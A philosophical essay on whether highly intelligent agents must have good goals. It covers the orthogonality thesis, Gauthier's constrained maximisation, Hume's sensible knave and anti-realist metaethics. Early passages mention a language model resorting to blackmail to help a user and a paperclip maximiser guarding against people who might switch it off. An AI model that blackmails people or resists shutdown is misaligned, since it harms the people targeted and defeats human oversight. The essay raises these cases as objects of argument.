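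Heylighen also claims that large language models, which learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, absorb the writers' values as they learn which continuations of a text are plausible. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, he argues, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a plausible step. He puts the probability of such a suggestion at zero.

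This is too confident, even given the rest of his paper. He describes how a model might try to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and says developers need to add safeguards against this. If a model can resort to blackmail while trying to be helpful, absorbing human values doesn't reliably keep it from using harmful means. Human writing contains plenty of blackmail, and not all humans are kind.

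The argument from the frame problem is more interesting because it applies to possible agents in general, not just existing ones. It shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on the agent's goal. A good chess player learns to notice weak pawns and exposed kings, and does so for the single aim of winning. A paperclip maximiser could learn to notice steel, energy supplies and people who might switch it off. It would have many subordinate concerns, but it would not have to care about people.

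The link between knowledge and values in living things doesn't favour kindness either. According to Heylighen, perception and learning evolved to serve an organism's survival and growth. A tiger understands deer very well because it needs to hunt them. The malicious nurse's intelligence is also "value-laden" in this sense, since he notices every sign that a patient is getting worse.

If Heylighen is right about evolved minds and language models, some combinations of intelligence and goals may be much rarer or harder to produce than the graph with two axes suggests. That would matter to anyone predicting what such systems will do, but it wouldn't refute Bostrom's thesis that these combinations are possible.

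### What the thesis leaves open

Suppose the orthogonality thesis is true and someone builds a paperclip maximiser that understands the world better than any human. A moral rationalist can still call it irrational because, although it is brilliant at finding means to its ends, it can't respond to reasons about the ends themselves. Korsgaard claims that reasons must be able to move rational agents, so a machine that isn't moved by them might not be fully rational. The rationalist therefore needs a weaker claim than Häggström's third condition, which requires that every sufficiently intelligent agent actually be moved.

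The rationalist must explain why the missing capacity belongs to reason. A colour-blind physicist may know everything about wavelengths and be unable to see red, but nobody thinks this makes the physicist irrational. Recognising that agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it may be more like colour vision than like logic. If so, the maximiser lacks that capacity but isn't reasoning badly.

Suppose the thesis is false, and every highly intelligent agent is kind. This would not show that cruelty is irrational. The only workable way to build a powerful mind might give it sympathy as a side effect. We would need to know that these agents became kind by recognising a reason to be, and we couldn't infer that just from the fact that they were all kind.

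The maximiser also shows how much Nagel's argument depends on the agent's attitude to itself. The malicious nurse takes aspirin because his head hurts, so we can ask him why other people's headaches don't count. The maximiser protects itself only because surviving lets it make more paperclips, and it would melt itself down if that produced one more. It has no concern for its own welfare that we could ask it to extend to anyone else.

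## Whether asocial goals defeat themselves among other agents

A paperclip maximiser that cares about nobody may still need other people's steel. If they won't sell to an agent they can't trust, its own goal gives it a reason to be trustworthy. Some philosophers have hoped to derive much of morality this way. They argue that an agent living among others will get more of whatever it wants if it keeps its agreements.

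### The Foole and the sensible knave

Thomas Hobbes argued for a version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" (available online from Standard Ebooks). He answers a character called the Foole, who says that since each of us has to look after ourselves, it can't be against reason to break an agreement when doing so benefits us. The Foole accepts that people call this injustice, but asks what reason he has to avoid it, especially if he could gain a kingdom and so be beyond the power of anyone who objected.

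Hobbes replies that nobody can survive alone when anyone may turn out to be an enemy, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks an agreement declares that he thinks it reasonable to cheat the people who help him. No group would knowingly take such a man in, so his safety depends on other people's mistakes, and he can't count on those. He may get away with it, but his choice is still reckless. Hobbes says the same about seizing a throne. The rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, others learn from his example to do the same to him.

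This is a good reply to a Foole who announces his principles, but not to someone who cheats in secret. The sensible knave in Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the character Railton borrowed, has noticed this. He agrees that honesty is a good general policy and follows it nearly all the time, cheating only when he stands to gain a lot and will do little damage to the society he depends on. Hume admits that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be difficult to satisfy. He mentions the pleasure of a clear conscience, which the knave doesn't feel, and the danger that someone who means to cheat in moderation will give in to a larger temptation and lose everyone's trust. That danger is real, but it mainly gives the knave a reason to cheat more carefully.

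Hobbes's reply also assumes that the agent wants to stay alive. He considers people who think they will earn a reward in heaven by killing their ruler, and answers that nobody has natural knowledge of such a reward. That might dissuade an assassin who hopes for heaven, but not one who simply wants the ruler dead more than he wants to live.

### A disposition that other people can read

David Gauthier tried to answer both the Foole and the knave in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He requires an agent's preferences to be coherent, as the utility axioms do, but doesn't criticise their content. He also avoids assuming that people care about each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains. He wants to show that agents would have reason to be moral even if they had only non-tuistic preferences, his term for preferences that include no concern for other people's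 interests.

Suppose you and a stranger agree to swap sealed parcels by post. Each of you can send the goods or an empty box, and you will never deal with each other again. The table gives your utility for each combination, and the stranger's situation is the same.

| | Partner sends the goods | Partner sends an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| You send the goods | 3 | 0 |
| You send an empty box | 5 | 1 |

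In this prisoner's dilemma, you do better by sending an empty box whatever your partner does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Your partner can reason the same way, so you both end up with 1 when you could both have had 3.

Gauthier calls an agent who always takes the higher number a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement if it expects its partner to keep it too, even when it could gain by cheating. But it sends an empty box to anyone it takes for a cheat. It doesn't keep agreements just to protect its reputation. A merchant who deals honestly today to keep his customers tomorrow is a straightforward maximiser with foresight, and the knave could do the same.

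Constrained maximisers have an advantage only if other people can tell what they are like. Gauthier thinks that human dispositions are translucent: we can't read each other perfectly, but we do better than guessing. Whether constraint is advantageous then depends on the chance p that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, the chance q that a constrained maximiser is fooled and exploited by a straightforward one, and the share r of constrained maximisers in the population. Everyone meets one partner at random, and if neither cooperates, both get 1.

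A constrained maximiser starts from that 1. It gains 2 more if it meets one of its own kind and they recognise each other, which has a chance of rp. It loses 1 if it meets a cheat and falls for the trick, which has a chance of (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1, and gains 4 more if it meets a constrained maximiser and fools it, which has a chance of rq. So their expected utilities are:

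- Constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward: 1 + 4rq

Constraint pays when the first expression is larger than the second, which means that 2rp must exceed (1 + 3r)q. Dividing both sides by 2rq gives the condition:

p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r)

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | about 2.06 |

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers therefore do better only if they are more than two and a half times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a straightforward maximiser. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, for example, constrained maximisers can expect 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.4. But if only a tenth of the population is constrained, the same values of p and q give constrained maximisers 0.98 and straightforward maximisers 1.08.

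The threshold never falls below 2, however many cooperators there are. If nobody could tell cooperators from cheats, p would be no higher than q, and the knave would be right to cheat. Gauthier points out that constrained maximisers have good reason to become better at spotting cheats. But cheats have just as much reason to become better at hiding, and a talented liar can do better than the average cheat. In the population that is half constrained, a cheat who fools cooperators 40% of the time expects 1.8, but would expect only 1.7, like everyone else who is constrained, if he reformed. Gauthier's argument therefore answers an average knave, but not one as skilled at deception as Hume's was supposed to be.

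The calculation also treats r as fixed. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's argument therefore works only for a single agent who joins a population of people who follow rules without choosing them rationally. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they all choose. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the two dispositions do equally well when a fifth of the population is constrained. An agent should become constrained if they expect a larger share than that, but not if they expect a smaller one. A population of perfectly rational cheats could therefore stay as it is, since each would be right not to reform alone.

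### When the parcel has already arrived

Suppose that being a constrained maximiser benefits you, and that you have become one. Your partner's parcel arrives first, and the goods are inside. You can now send yours and get 3, or send an empty box and get 5. Nothing you do will change what your partner has already sent. Being the sort of person who would send the goods was useful, but it is harder to see why sending them is rational now.

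A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* shows that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, so threats no longer work on him. He was rational to take the drug, but he is still acting irrationally when he then begs the robber to go on hurting him.

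Gauthier replies in *Morals by Agreement* that we should apply the test of maximising utility to dispositions, not to individual choices. If no other disposition would serve you better than the one you have, the choices that express it are rational. Parfit's case is a problem for this view, because the view seems to imply that the drugged man's behaviour is rational.

Gauthier later narrowed his claim. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he held that it is rational to carry out a plan if you do better by carrying it out than you would have done by never adopting it. You would have got 1 if nobody had trusted you, so on this view you should send the goods and get 3. Someone whose threat has failed would usually have been better off never making it, so he needn't carry it out. This explains the difference between promises and threats well. But the knave will say that 1 is no longer an option,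 because he still has the goods and is choosing between 3 and 5.

By 2013, Gauthier had stopped describing his rational agents as maximisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he now saw them as cooperators who aim for Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody could have more without someone else having less. He changed his conception of rational action without adding concern for others to the agents' motives. On this new conception, the knave is irrational when he cheats a willing partner. The original argument was impressive because it started from a conception of rationality that the knave already accepted, but he has no obvious reason to accept the new one.

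### People with nothing to offer

Agents willing to keep a fair agreement also need to know which agreements are fair. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier measures each person's concession as a share of the most that person could have gained from the deal, and he chooses the deal that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose two farmers can dig a channel that brings them 100 barrels of water a day. One could use all of it, but the other's field can take only 60. If each farmer cares only about usable water, Gauthier's rule gives them 62.5 and 37.5 barrels, so that each gives up 37.5% of the most he could have gained.

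A third neighbour is too ill to dig and cannot interfere with the channel. The farmers would lose water by including him and get nothing in return, so they have no reason to bargain with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of this kind may exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals from the realm of justice, which some critics find completely unacceptable.

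Hobbes could largely avoid this problem because he thought people were roughly equal, and that even if they weren't, those who believed themselves equal would make peace only on equal terms. Hume imagined a rational species that lived among us but was too weak ever to make us feel its resentment. He thought we would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but that justice would place no restraint on us. An agent without such humane feeling would then have no reason to spare them.

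Gauthier restricts what the strong may do to people they want to bargain with. Under a rule he adapts from John Locke, nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making the others worse off. He supports this with a story about masters who offer to stop using force if their slaves agree to keep serving them. Once the force is gone, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving, because only the force had made the offer attractive. So a bargain that rests on past coercion tends to be unstable.

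The story should worry masters only if they can't bring the whips back. If they can, the former slaves have the same reason to obey as before. And masters who want the slaves' land rather than their labour don't need the slaves to keep an agreement.

### Agents that want others to lose

The farmers can bargain because some division of the water suits them both better than having no channel. This may not be true of an agent that cares about its partner's losses. Suppose the payoffs in the parcel game are gold coins, and one player wants only for the other to have as few as possible. The other player gets 3 coins if both send the goods and 1 if both send empty boxes, so the spiteful player prefers two empty boxes. Any outcome that is better for the other player is worse for the spiteful one, so they have no shared gain to divide.

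A mildly spiteful agent, which counts its own coins and subtracts half of its partner's, would still like to cooperate, since it gets 1.5 from an honest swap and 0.5 from two empty boxes. But being cheated is now worse for it, because it also minds the cheat's success, and cheating someone else is relatively more attractive. When half the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 7.5 before constraint benefits this agent, compared with 2.5 for an agent that counts only its own coins. If it minded its partner's coins as much as it valued its own, an honest swap would be no better for it than two empty boxes.

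According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Rawls and Gauthier held that envy and spite are irrational because they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. This would criticize what the agent wants, which Gauthier's theory otherwise avoids doing. But an agent loses by missing out on cooperation only if it wanted what cooperation would have brought. The purely spiteful player wants its partner to have few coins, and it gets that. We could say it has done badly only by counting its own coins, which it doesn't care about.

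Spite could still be inconvenient for an agent that also wants other things. If its partners could see the spite and refused to deal with the agent, it might do better by its present standards if it got rid of the spite. Like the paperclip maximiser that changed its goal in exchange for a heap of paperclips, it would have learned only that keeping its goal meant getting less of what it wanted.

Hobbes attacks cruelty more directly. He says that revenge should aim at some future good, such as correcting the offender, and that glorying in someone's hurt with no such aim is "contrary to reason" because it serves no end. This is a fair criticism of someone who gets nothing he wanted from revenge. But for Gibbard's coherent Caligula, other people's suffering is itself the end. Hobbes adds that hurting people without reason leads to war, but this gives Caligula a reason to choose victims who can't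 fight back.

Caligula can also bargain with anyone who doesn't mind what happens to his victims. Two sadists who hunt together could divide their captives by Gauthier's rule and never cheat each other. They would be constrained maximisers, and their honesty with each other would help them hurt more people than either could alone.

Gauthier hoped for more than honest dealing. He thought that people who live under fair arrangements would come to value those arrangements and care about the people they cooperate with. This does happen to many people, but it depends on human psychology, and an agent that never develops these attitudes has made no error by Gauthier's standards. Anita Superson objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that Gauthier answers the sceptic who asks for a reason to be moral, but not the one who says it is enough to act morally without moral motives.

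The malicious nurse could be that second sceptic. Suppose his colleagues are good at reading people, and he finds that he can keep his job, his friends and his freedom only by becoming someone who really won't harm a patient. If he wants those things enough, Gauthier's argument gives him a reason to change how he acts, but not to stop wishing his patients would die. He may keep that wish through thirty years of faultless nursing.

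## What anti-realists can say about bad goals

Suppose a man tortures people because he wants them to suffer. He knows what his victims go through, his preferences are coherent, and he cheats nobody whose help he needs. Most of us would say his goal is wrong, and some would add that it is irrational. An anti-realist about morality has to decide how to interpret both statements, and so does a realist who thinks all reasons come from desires.

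### If every moral claim is false

J. L. Mackie thought that claims like "his goal is wrong" were false. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that people who call torture wrong are trying to report a fact that gives everyone a reason not to torture, whatever they want, and that there are no such facts. On this view, called error theory, moral claims are sincere attempts to describe the world, but they are all false, just as atheists think all claims about what God has commanded are false.

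One of Mackie's arguments against moral facts was that moral codes vary a great deal between societies. He thought people's different ways of life explained this better than the idea that some societies misperceive the moral facts. He also argued that moral facts would be very strange. A hot stove gives you a reason to keep your hand away only if you mind being burned. The wrongness of torture would have to give the torturer a reason to stop even if stopping served nothing he cared about, and Mackie knew of nothing else in the universe that worked like this.

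Richard Joyce defends a similar view in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), using the Polynesian word *tapu*. Polynesian speakers applied the word to things they thought carried a kind of pollution. A visitor who doesn't believe in the pollution could decide that "tapu" just means "forbidden by local custom", and then agree that many things are tapu. But the speakers meant more than that, so Joyce thinks the visitor should say that nothing is tapu.

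Joyce thinks "wrong" means more than "against the rules". In one of his examples, the Romans force Celadus to fight as a gladiator, and the rules of combat forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes. If Celadus throws sand to save his life, he breaks the rules, but the rules gave him no real reason to fight fairly. When we tell a torturer that he is doing wrong, we imply that he does have a real reason to stop. Joyce thinks our claim is false because the torturer has no such reason.

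Error theorists can still accept reasons that come from desires. Joyce thinks you have a reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were well informed and reasoning properly, and he doesn't expect everyone's reasons to converge. "His goal is irrational" is therefore false as well, but this time the explanation concerns the torturer in particular. Nothing is wrong, according to error theory, whereas plenty of people are irrational and he doesn't happen to be one of them. (Error theorists don't conclude that torture is fine. "Torture is permissible" is also a moral claim, and most of them reject it too.)

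### The smoking room

Error theory relies on the premise that calling a goal wrong implies that everyone has a reason not to pursue it. Foot rejected this premise five years before Mackie's book appeared. She was arguing against Kant, who distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which require an action because it serves one of your ends, from categorical imperatives, which require it whatever your ends are.

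Suppose we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, because we think he is going home. If we learn that he is going somewhere else, we withdraw the advice. But we don't withdraw "you should not torture people" when the listener explains that he enjoys it. Foot agrees with Kant about this difference, but she points out that "should" works the same way in etiquette as in morality. If your hosts write an invitation in the third person, you should answer in the third person, even if you think the rule is nonsense. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't apologise for a mistake when he learns that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him.

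So a rule can apply to people whatever they want without giving all of them a reason to follow it. Moral rules clearly apply to the torturer, and Foot asks what could show that they also give him a reason. People say that morality is inescapable, or that we "have to" obey it, but the ordinary senses of "have to" don't fit the torturer. A man has to go along when strong men are pulling him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds at a certain time, but only while she accepts her job. Foot suspects that we are left with only a feeling, produced by strict moral teaching. You can feel as if you are falling when you aren't, and nobody invents a special sense of "falling" to make the feeling accurate.

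On this view, it is true that the torturer's goal is wrong, and he can't rebut this by saying that he doesn't care. But his goal isn't irrational, because Foot counts actions as irrational when they defeat the agent's own purposes, and his don't.

Some readers will object that this makes morality as optional as table manners. Foot replies that people can care about others' suffering for its own sake, and that someone who helps for this reason has the virtue of charity, whether or not he thinks reason requires it. Hardly anyone would sacrifice much for etiquette, but many people sacrifice a great deal for liberty and justice. She says that during the siege of Leningrad, people were protected from the Germans only by the contingent fact that other citizens shared their loyalty, and this didn't alarm them. Her reply works well for people who already care, but it gives us no way to persuade the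 torturer, and Foot doesn't claim that it does.

Foot later rejected the comparison with etiquette, according to *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (2021), an article for teachers by Women in Parenthesis. Her logical point still holds, because it needs only one example of a "should" that applies to people without giving them reasons. Joyce can still say that most speakers intend moral claims to have more authority than smoking-room rules, and he may well be right. Foot's view would then be a proposal to keep calling things wrong without implying the extra authority. Joyce would compare this to the visitor who redefines "tapu".

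### Rafters that ought to have been thicker

Railton gives moral realists a way to accept the same verdict about the torturer's reasons. He separates thirteen questions about morality that people often conflate. This lets him hold that moral judgments are sometimes true while denying that every rational agent has a reason to act on them, as he did when discussing the sensible knave.

He uses the example of a roof that collapsed under heavy snow to explain how an "ought" could state a fact. Someone says that the rafters ought to have been 2 × 8s instead of 2 × 6s. This helps explain the collapse, and we can restate it without "ought" by saying that a roof of that design needs at least 2 × 8 rafters to hold that much snow. The restatement works because everyone takes for granted that builders want roofs to stay up.

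Railton's proposed standard for moral rightness is, roughly, what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Torturing people for pleasure fails this standard, and the torturer can work that out for himself. But someone who doesn't care about other people's interests may have no reason to meet the standard, just as someone who wants the roof to collapse has no reason to buy thicker rafters.

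Hume assumed that moral facts, if they existed, would give every rational being a reason to act. If an agent's reasons depend on its desires, it follows that there are no moral facts. Mackie's argument has a similar structure. Railton agrees that reasons depend on desires but drops the assumption that moral facts must give everyone reasons. He admits that his realism "may not make morality serious enough" for some people. Mackie would probably say that a fact the torturer can cheerfully ignore isn't what anyone meant by wrongness. This is a serious objection to Railton's account of what "wrong" means, but it doesn't help show that the torturer is irrational.

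### Calling a goal irrational to express a norm

Expressivists think that moral claims mainly express attitudes. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard extends this idea to claims about rationality. On his view, to call something rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. If I call your fear of a dog irrational, I am expressing my acceptance of norms that forbid the fear, not reporting a property of it. Gibbard explains "wrong" in terms of norms for feelings. Roughly, someone who calls an act wrong accepts norms that support guilt in the person who did it and anger in others.

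Suppose Alice and Ben know all the same facts about the torturer. Alice accepts norms that call for anger at torturers, but also a norm that lets people pursue whatever they coherently want, so she calls his goal wrong but not irrational. Ben accepts a norm against wanting anyone's agony for its own sake, so he calls it both wrong and irrational. On Gibbard's account of these words, neither has misused "irrational" or overlooked a fact. They disagree about which norms to accept, and they would have to argue about the norms themselves.

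Ben can apply his norm to people who reject it. He can even say that the torturer's goal would be irrational if nobody accepted the norm, because he is expressing his own view of that imaginary situation. Simon Blackburn argues the same way about morality. He says that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, and that it would still hurt them if we all came to approve of it. This is his reply to the objection that, for an expressivist, our approval would make it right. He is therefore willing to say it is true that the torturer's goal is wrong, and he calls his attempt to justify this way of talking quasi-realism.

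Blackburn sees less need to call the goal irrational. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he sides with Hume and looks for the fault in what cruel people care about, and we have plenty of words for faults of that kind.

Expressivism therefore lets Ben use both sentences sincerely, but it doesn't give him much with which to persuade the torturer. When Ben calls the goal irrational, the torturer learns which norms Ben accepts and that Ben wants him to accept them too, but not that anything he already believes or wants commits him to stopping. Ben hasn't misled anyone about this if he understands "irrational" as Gibbard does. If he hopes the word will make the torturer feel caught in a mistake, Williams's charge of bluff looks fair.

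### Reasons from where the agent stands

Sharon Street, who defended the man who ignores Tuesdays, thinks there are facts about an agent's reasons, but that the agent's own values produce them. This is a form of constructivism. According to "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), something is a reason for you if the judgment that it is one would withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons.

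For example, a woman may think she has a reason to shun her brother because he married outside their religion. If she believes much more firmly that people's marriages are their own business, then her judgment about her brother fails by her own standards, and she was wrong about her reasons. The torturer's judgments pass this test, and Street accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people.

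Gibbard and Street are both anti-realists, but they interpret the question of what the torturer has reason to do differently. A speaker who follows Gibbard applies her own norms to him, so Ben can say that the torturer has no reason to torture anyone. Street judges by the torturer's values, so she has to say that he does have a reason. His reason doesn't count against our stopping him, because our reasons come from our own values.

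It is less clear what Street should say about "his goal is wrong". The sentence is false if "wrong" implies that he has a reason to stop, but it can be true if "wrong" only means that his goal fails by standards we accept. Her view also has difficulty with cruel people whose values conflict. If none of a man's judgments about reasons is firmer than the rest, it is hard to know which ones he should use to scrutinise the others, and he may end up with no reason to do anything.

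| View | "His goal is wrong" | "His goal is irrational" |
|---|---|---|
| Mackie and Joyce | False, like every such claim | False |
| Foot in 1972 | True | False |
| Railton | True | False |
| Gibbard | Expresses norms for guilt and anger | Expresses norms against the goal, which a speaker need not accept |
| Blackburn | True, in the sense that quasi-realism allows | Usually the wrong complaint |
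| Street | Depends on whether "wrong" implies a reason for him | False |
| Moral rationalism | True | True |

Mackie denies that moral claims are true and Foot accepts that some are, but both think the torturer need not be irrational. Railton also accepts that some moral claims are true, but he disagrees with the moral rationalist, who thinks the torturer is irrational. Proving that torture is wrong would therefore not show that every torturer has a reason to stop. Error theory about morality would also not show that he has no reason to stop, because Parfit's argument about agony is about reasons, not morality.

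### Companions in guilt

Most of these anti-realists and realists would still call Jo irrational, because she intends the most violent murder possible and won't pick up the cleaver. Their opponents ask where this criticism gets its authority. Mackie himself named their strategy. He said that the best way to defend objective values would be to find "companions in guilt", other things we accept that are just as strange. The norm of taking the means to one's ends looks like a good candidate:

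1. Suppose that no norm binds agents who don't care about it.
2. Then the norm of taking the means to one's ends doesn't bind agents who don't care about that norm.
3. If Jo doesn't care about it, she is no more at fault than the torturer.
4. But Jo is at fault, so some norms do bind agents who don't care about them.

A subjectivist might reply that everyone wants to take the means to their ends. Finlay, who attacks the rationalists' case in *Against All Reason?* (2023), reports their answer that such a desire would be contingent. They think the requirement to take the means to one's ends would still apply to an agent who lacked it. James Dreier argues in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997) that the desire wouldn't help even if we had it. If we gave Jo a new desire to take the means to her ends, picking up the cleaver would become a means to satisfying that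 desire too. But if she could ignore means before, she could ignore this one.

Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, finds a related problem with making utility maximisation an agent's highest end. To rank it above her other ends, the agent would have to compare it with them, and so treat it as an end she could give up. Hoffmann (2009) seems to offer a better view in *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*, which is that our commitment to taking the means to our ends comes from having ends at all, not from having any particular end. But that makes this norm independent of what the agent wants, which is what the rationalist wanted to show.

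In *The Authority of Reason*, Jean Hampton (1998) makes this point against people who think that science leaves no room for moral authority. She argues that we can't understand even instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority. A man is thirsty and knows where the tap is. Those are facts about his body and his beliefs. "He ought to go to the tap" adds that he would be making a mistake if he didn't, and that claim isn't part of either fact. If an "ought" with authority is too strange to exist in "the torturer ought to stop", it should be too strange to exist here.

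In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) reaches the stronger conclusion that reason can't require anyone to take the means to an end unless it also requires them to have certain ends. One of her examples is Howard, who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty but refuses because he has a horror of them. If his ends are whatever he actually pursues, then his end is avoiding injections, and he is achieving it. On that account nobody could ever violate the instrumental norm, and Korsgaard thinks such a norm can't guide anyone.

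We therefore need to distinguish Howard's ends from what he does. We could say that his ends are the things he has reason to want, but then we need reasons for ends, which subjectivists had hoped to avoid. Or we could say they are the things he "really" wants. Korsgaard replies that this means claiming he ought to pursue what he really wants and not what he is going to pursue, which is a requirement about ends and not only about means.

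Even if Korsgaard is right, the required ends might have nothing to do with other people. Howard's survival would be enough to convict him, and the torturer can care about his own survival as much as anyone does. Her argument makes room for moral authority, but it would take a separate argument to show that kindness is one of the required ends. (Some of Kant's defenders don't go this far: *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends his theory of hypothetical imperatives while arguing that instrumental norms could exist without moral ones.)

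### Hubin and the king who commanded the sunset

*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) defends the subjectivist using an example from *The Little Prince*. The king wants everyone to obey him, so he orders only what is going to happen anyway. Asked to command a sunset, he consults an almanac and commands one for about twenty to eight that evening. If subjectivism told people to do only what they were already going to do, it would be as empty as the king's orders.

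Hubin thinks it would be empty if an agent's preferences were nothing more than its choices, as some economists have held. He imagines Arnold, who sits in a Jacuzzi, uses the sauna, swims, and gets back into the Jacuzzi, paying a dollar each time. From the outside, this looks just like the stamp collector's trades. We don't think Arnold is irrational, because we assume he enjoys the changes. If choices were our only evidence, we would have to assume something similar about everyone, and nobody could fail to maximise utility.

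But subjectivists can distinguish what people value from what they do. Hubin's example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace, hoping her mother will soften, but only standing up to her would work. So given her own ends, Amelia has reason to do something that she isn't doing and isn't even trying to do. She might also have reason to give up an end. If she were wasting her life on a hopeless attempt to improve the relationship, she might achieve more of what she values if she could stop wanting a healthy one.

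So Howard can be irrational in refusing the injections if he values his life more than he minds them. Korsgaard complained that this adds a claim that he ought to pursue what he really wants. Hubin finds the complaint puzzling, since subjectivists have always said this. He thinks the real worry is about where reasons come from. Everyone agrees that if I have a reason to pursue an end, I have a reason to take the means. But subjectivists say we have no reasons for our ultimate ends, so it seems those ends can't give us reasons to take the means.

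Hubin answers with an argument from the philosophy of law. A parking regulation may be valid because a council made it under a statute, and the statute may be valid because a legislature passed it under a constitution. This chain of justification has to stop somewhere. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought we must presuppose that the most basic law is valid. H. L. A. Hart replied that the most basic law is neither valid nor invalid, but that people in the society accept it and it determines what counts as valid there. He compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which was the standard for whether other measurements in metres were correct but was not itself correct or incorrect.

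Hubin says that an agent's ultimate ends are likewise neither rational nor irrational. Calling an action rationally advisable for Amelia just means that it is suitably related to what she values. She can have reasons to take the means without first having reasons for her ends.

Hubin admits that this makes rational advisability less impressive. Such advice is given from the agent's own perspective, and the person giving it need not want the agent to follow it. Hubin would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have from their own perspective. Similarly, he can say that it may be rationally advisable for the torturer to soundproof his cellar, while hoping that the torturer doesn't do it.

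I think this reply succeeds against Korsgaard, because it lets a subjectivist criticise Howard without holding that any end is required. But a defender of morality could use the same reply. Basic moral standards might determine what counts as wrong, without any further ground, and the torturer would then fail by those standards just as Howard fails by the standard of his own values. Hubin can point out that Howard has a special relation to standards that come from his own values. That explains why Howard is more likely to listen. If Howard asks why he should care whether his actions serve his values, Hubin has no answer, and he says openly that people are free to find the question uninteresting.

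### Other ways to answer

Someone who wants a firmer basis for the instrumental norm could appeal to logic. *Defending Instrumental Reason* (1998) answers Hampton by arguing that the authority of instrumental reasoning is no more problematic than that of deduction, which few people want to deny. But Hampton could treat deduction as another companion in guilt, since someone who contradicts himself has reasoned badly even if he doesn't care about logic.

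Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, also explains Jo's fault by her beliefs. He rejects Korsgaard's view that choosing an end involves endorsing it as worth pursuing, because people can cleverly pursue ends they think they shouldn't. If Jo intends the murder, she believes that she can carry it out as planned. She also believes that she can do so only if she intends to use the cleaver, and she knows that she doesn't intend to. These beliefs conflict. Wallace can therefore fault Jo without requiring her to have any particular end, but he relies on a norm of consistent belief, and Jo could claim not to care about that either.

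Dreier offers the subjectivist a principled exception. Desires give an agent reasons only if the agent can be moved to take the means to satisfying them. Someone who rejected the instrumental norm altogether could therefore have no reasons to do anything, and gaining another desire wouldn't change that. Moral norms aren't indispensable in this way, because the torturer ignores them and still has plenty of reasons, including reasons to take the means to torturing.

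Enoch would object, as he did about agency, that a norm doesn't gain authority by being indispensable. But Dreier at least identifies a difference between the instrumental norm and morality that doesn't depend on which one subjectivists like.

An error theorist can refuse to defend the norm's authority. Jonas Olson argues in *Moral Error Theory* (2014) that claims about instrumental reasons are true if they only report how to satisfy desires. "Jo has a reason to use the cleaver" then means that using it would help bring about what she wants, which is an ordinary claim about cause and effect. If people mean that rationality itself requires Jo to use the cleaver, the error theorist says that this is false, just as moral claims are, so instrumental reasons don't help to defend morality on either reading.

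This is a good reply to Hampton, but it leaves the error theorist open to an objection from Railton. If claims about reasons can be true when we read them as claims about desires and their satisfaction, Railton will ask why claims about wrongness can't be true when we read them as claims about people's interests. The error theorist has to argue that authority is essential to the meaning of "wrong" and optional in the meaning of "reason". That may be so, but it is a claim about what two words mean, and people who use those words disagree about their meaning.

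### Rejecting the instrumental norm

Finlay thinks there is no command of reason to take the means to our ends, a conclusion that most subjectivists are trying to avoid. Such a command would have to be one that an agent could violate and that nobody could sensibly challenge, and he argues that no version of the instrumental norm meets both conditions.

Suppose a norm requires you to take the necessary means to any end you want. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and can get one only by stealing it, the norm requires him to steal it, which can't be right. So we revise the norm to let him give up the end instead. But suppose a woman values world peace and believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. The revised norm requires her to start killing people or to stop valuing peace, and she can reasonably refuse to do either.

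We might apply the norm only to the ends a person wills, not to everything they want. But if willing an end means actually pursuing it, a person who makes no attempt at the means may not count as willing the end. The norm would then be reasonable, but it would be hard to see how anyone could break it.

Finlay's argument against the simpler versions is strong. Intentions are harder for him, because people seem able to intend something for months, know what it requires and do nothing about it. He can say that some of these people have changed their minds and that others avoid thinking about the means. That probably describes a lot of us, but it is harder to believe that it describes everyone who has failed to take an obvious step towards something they intended.

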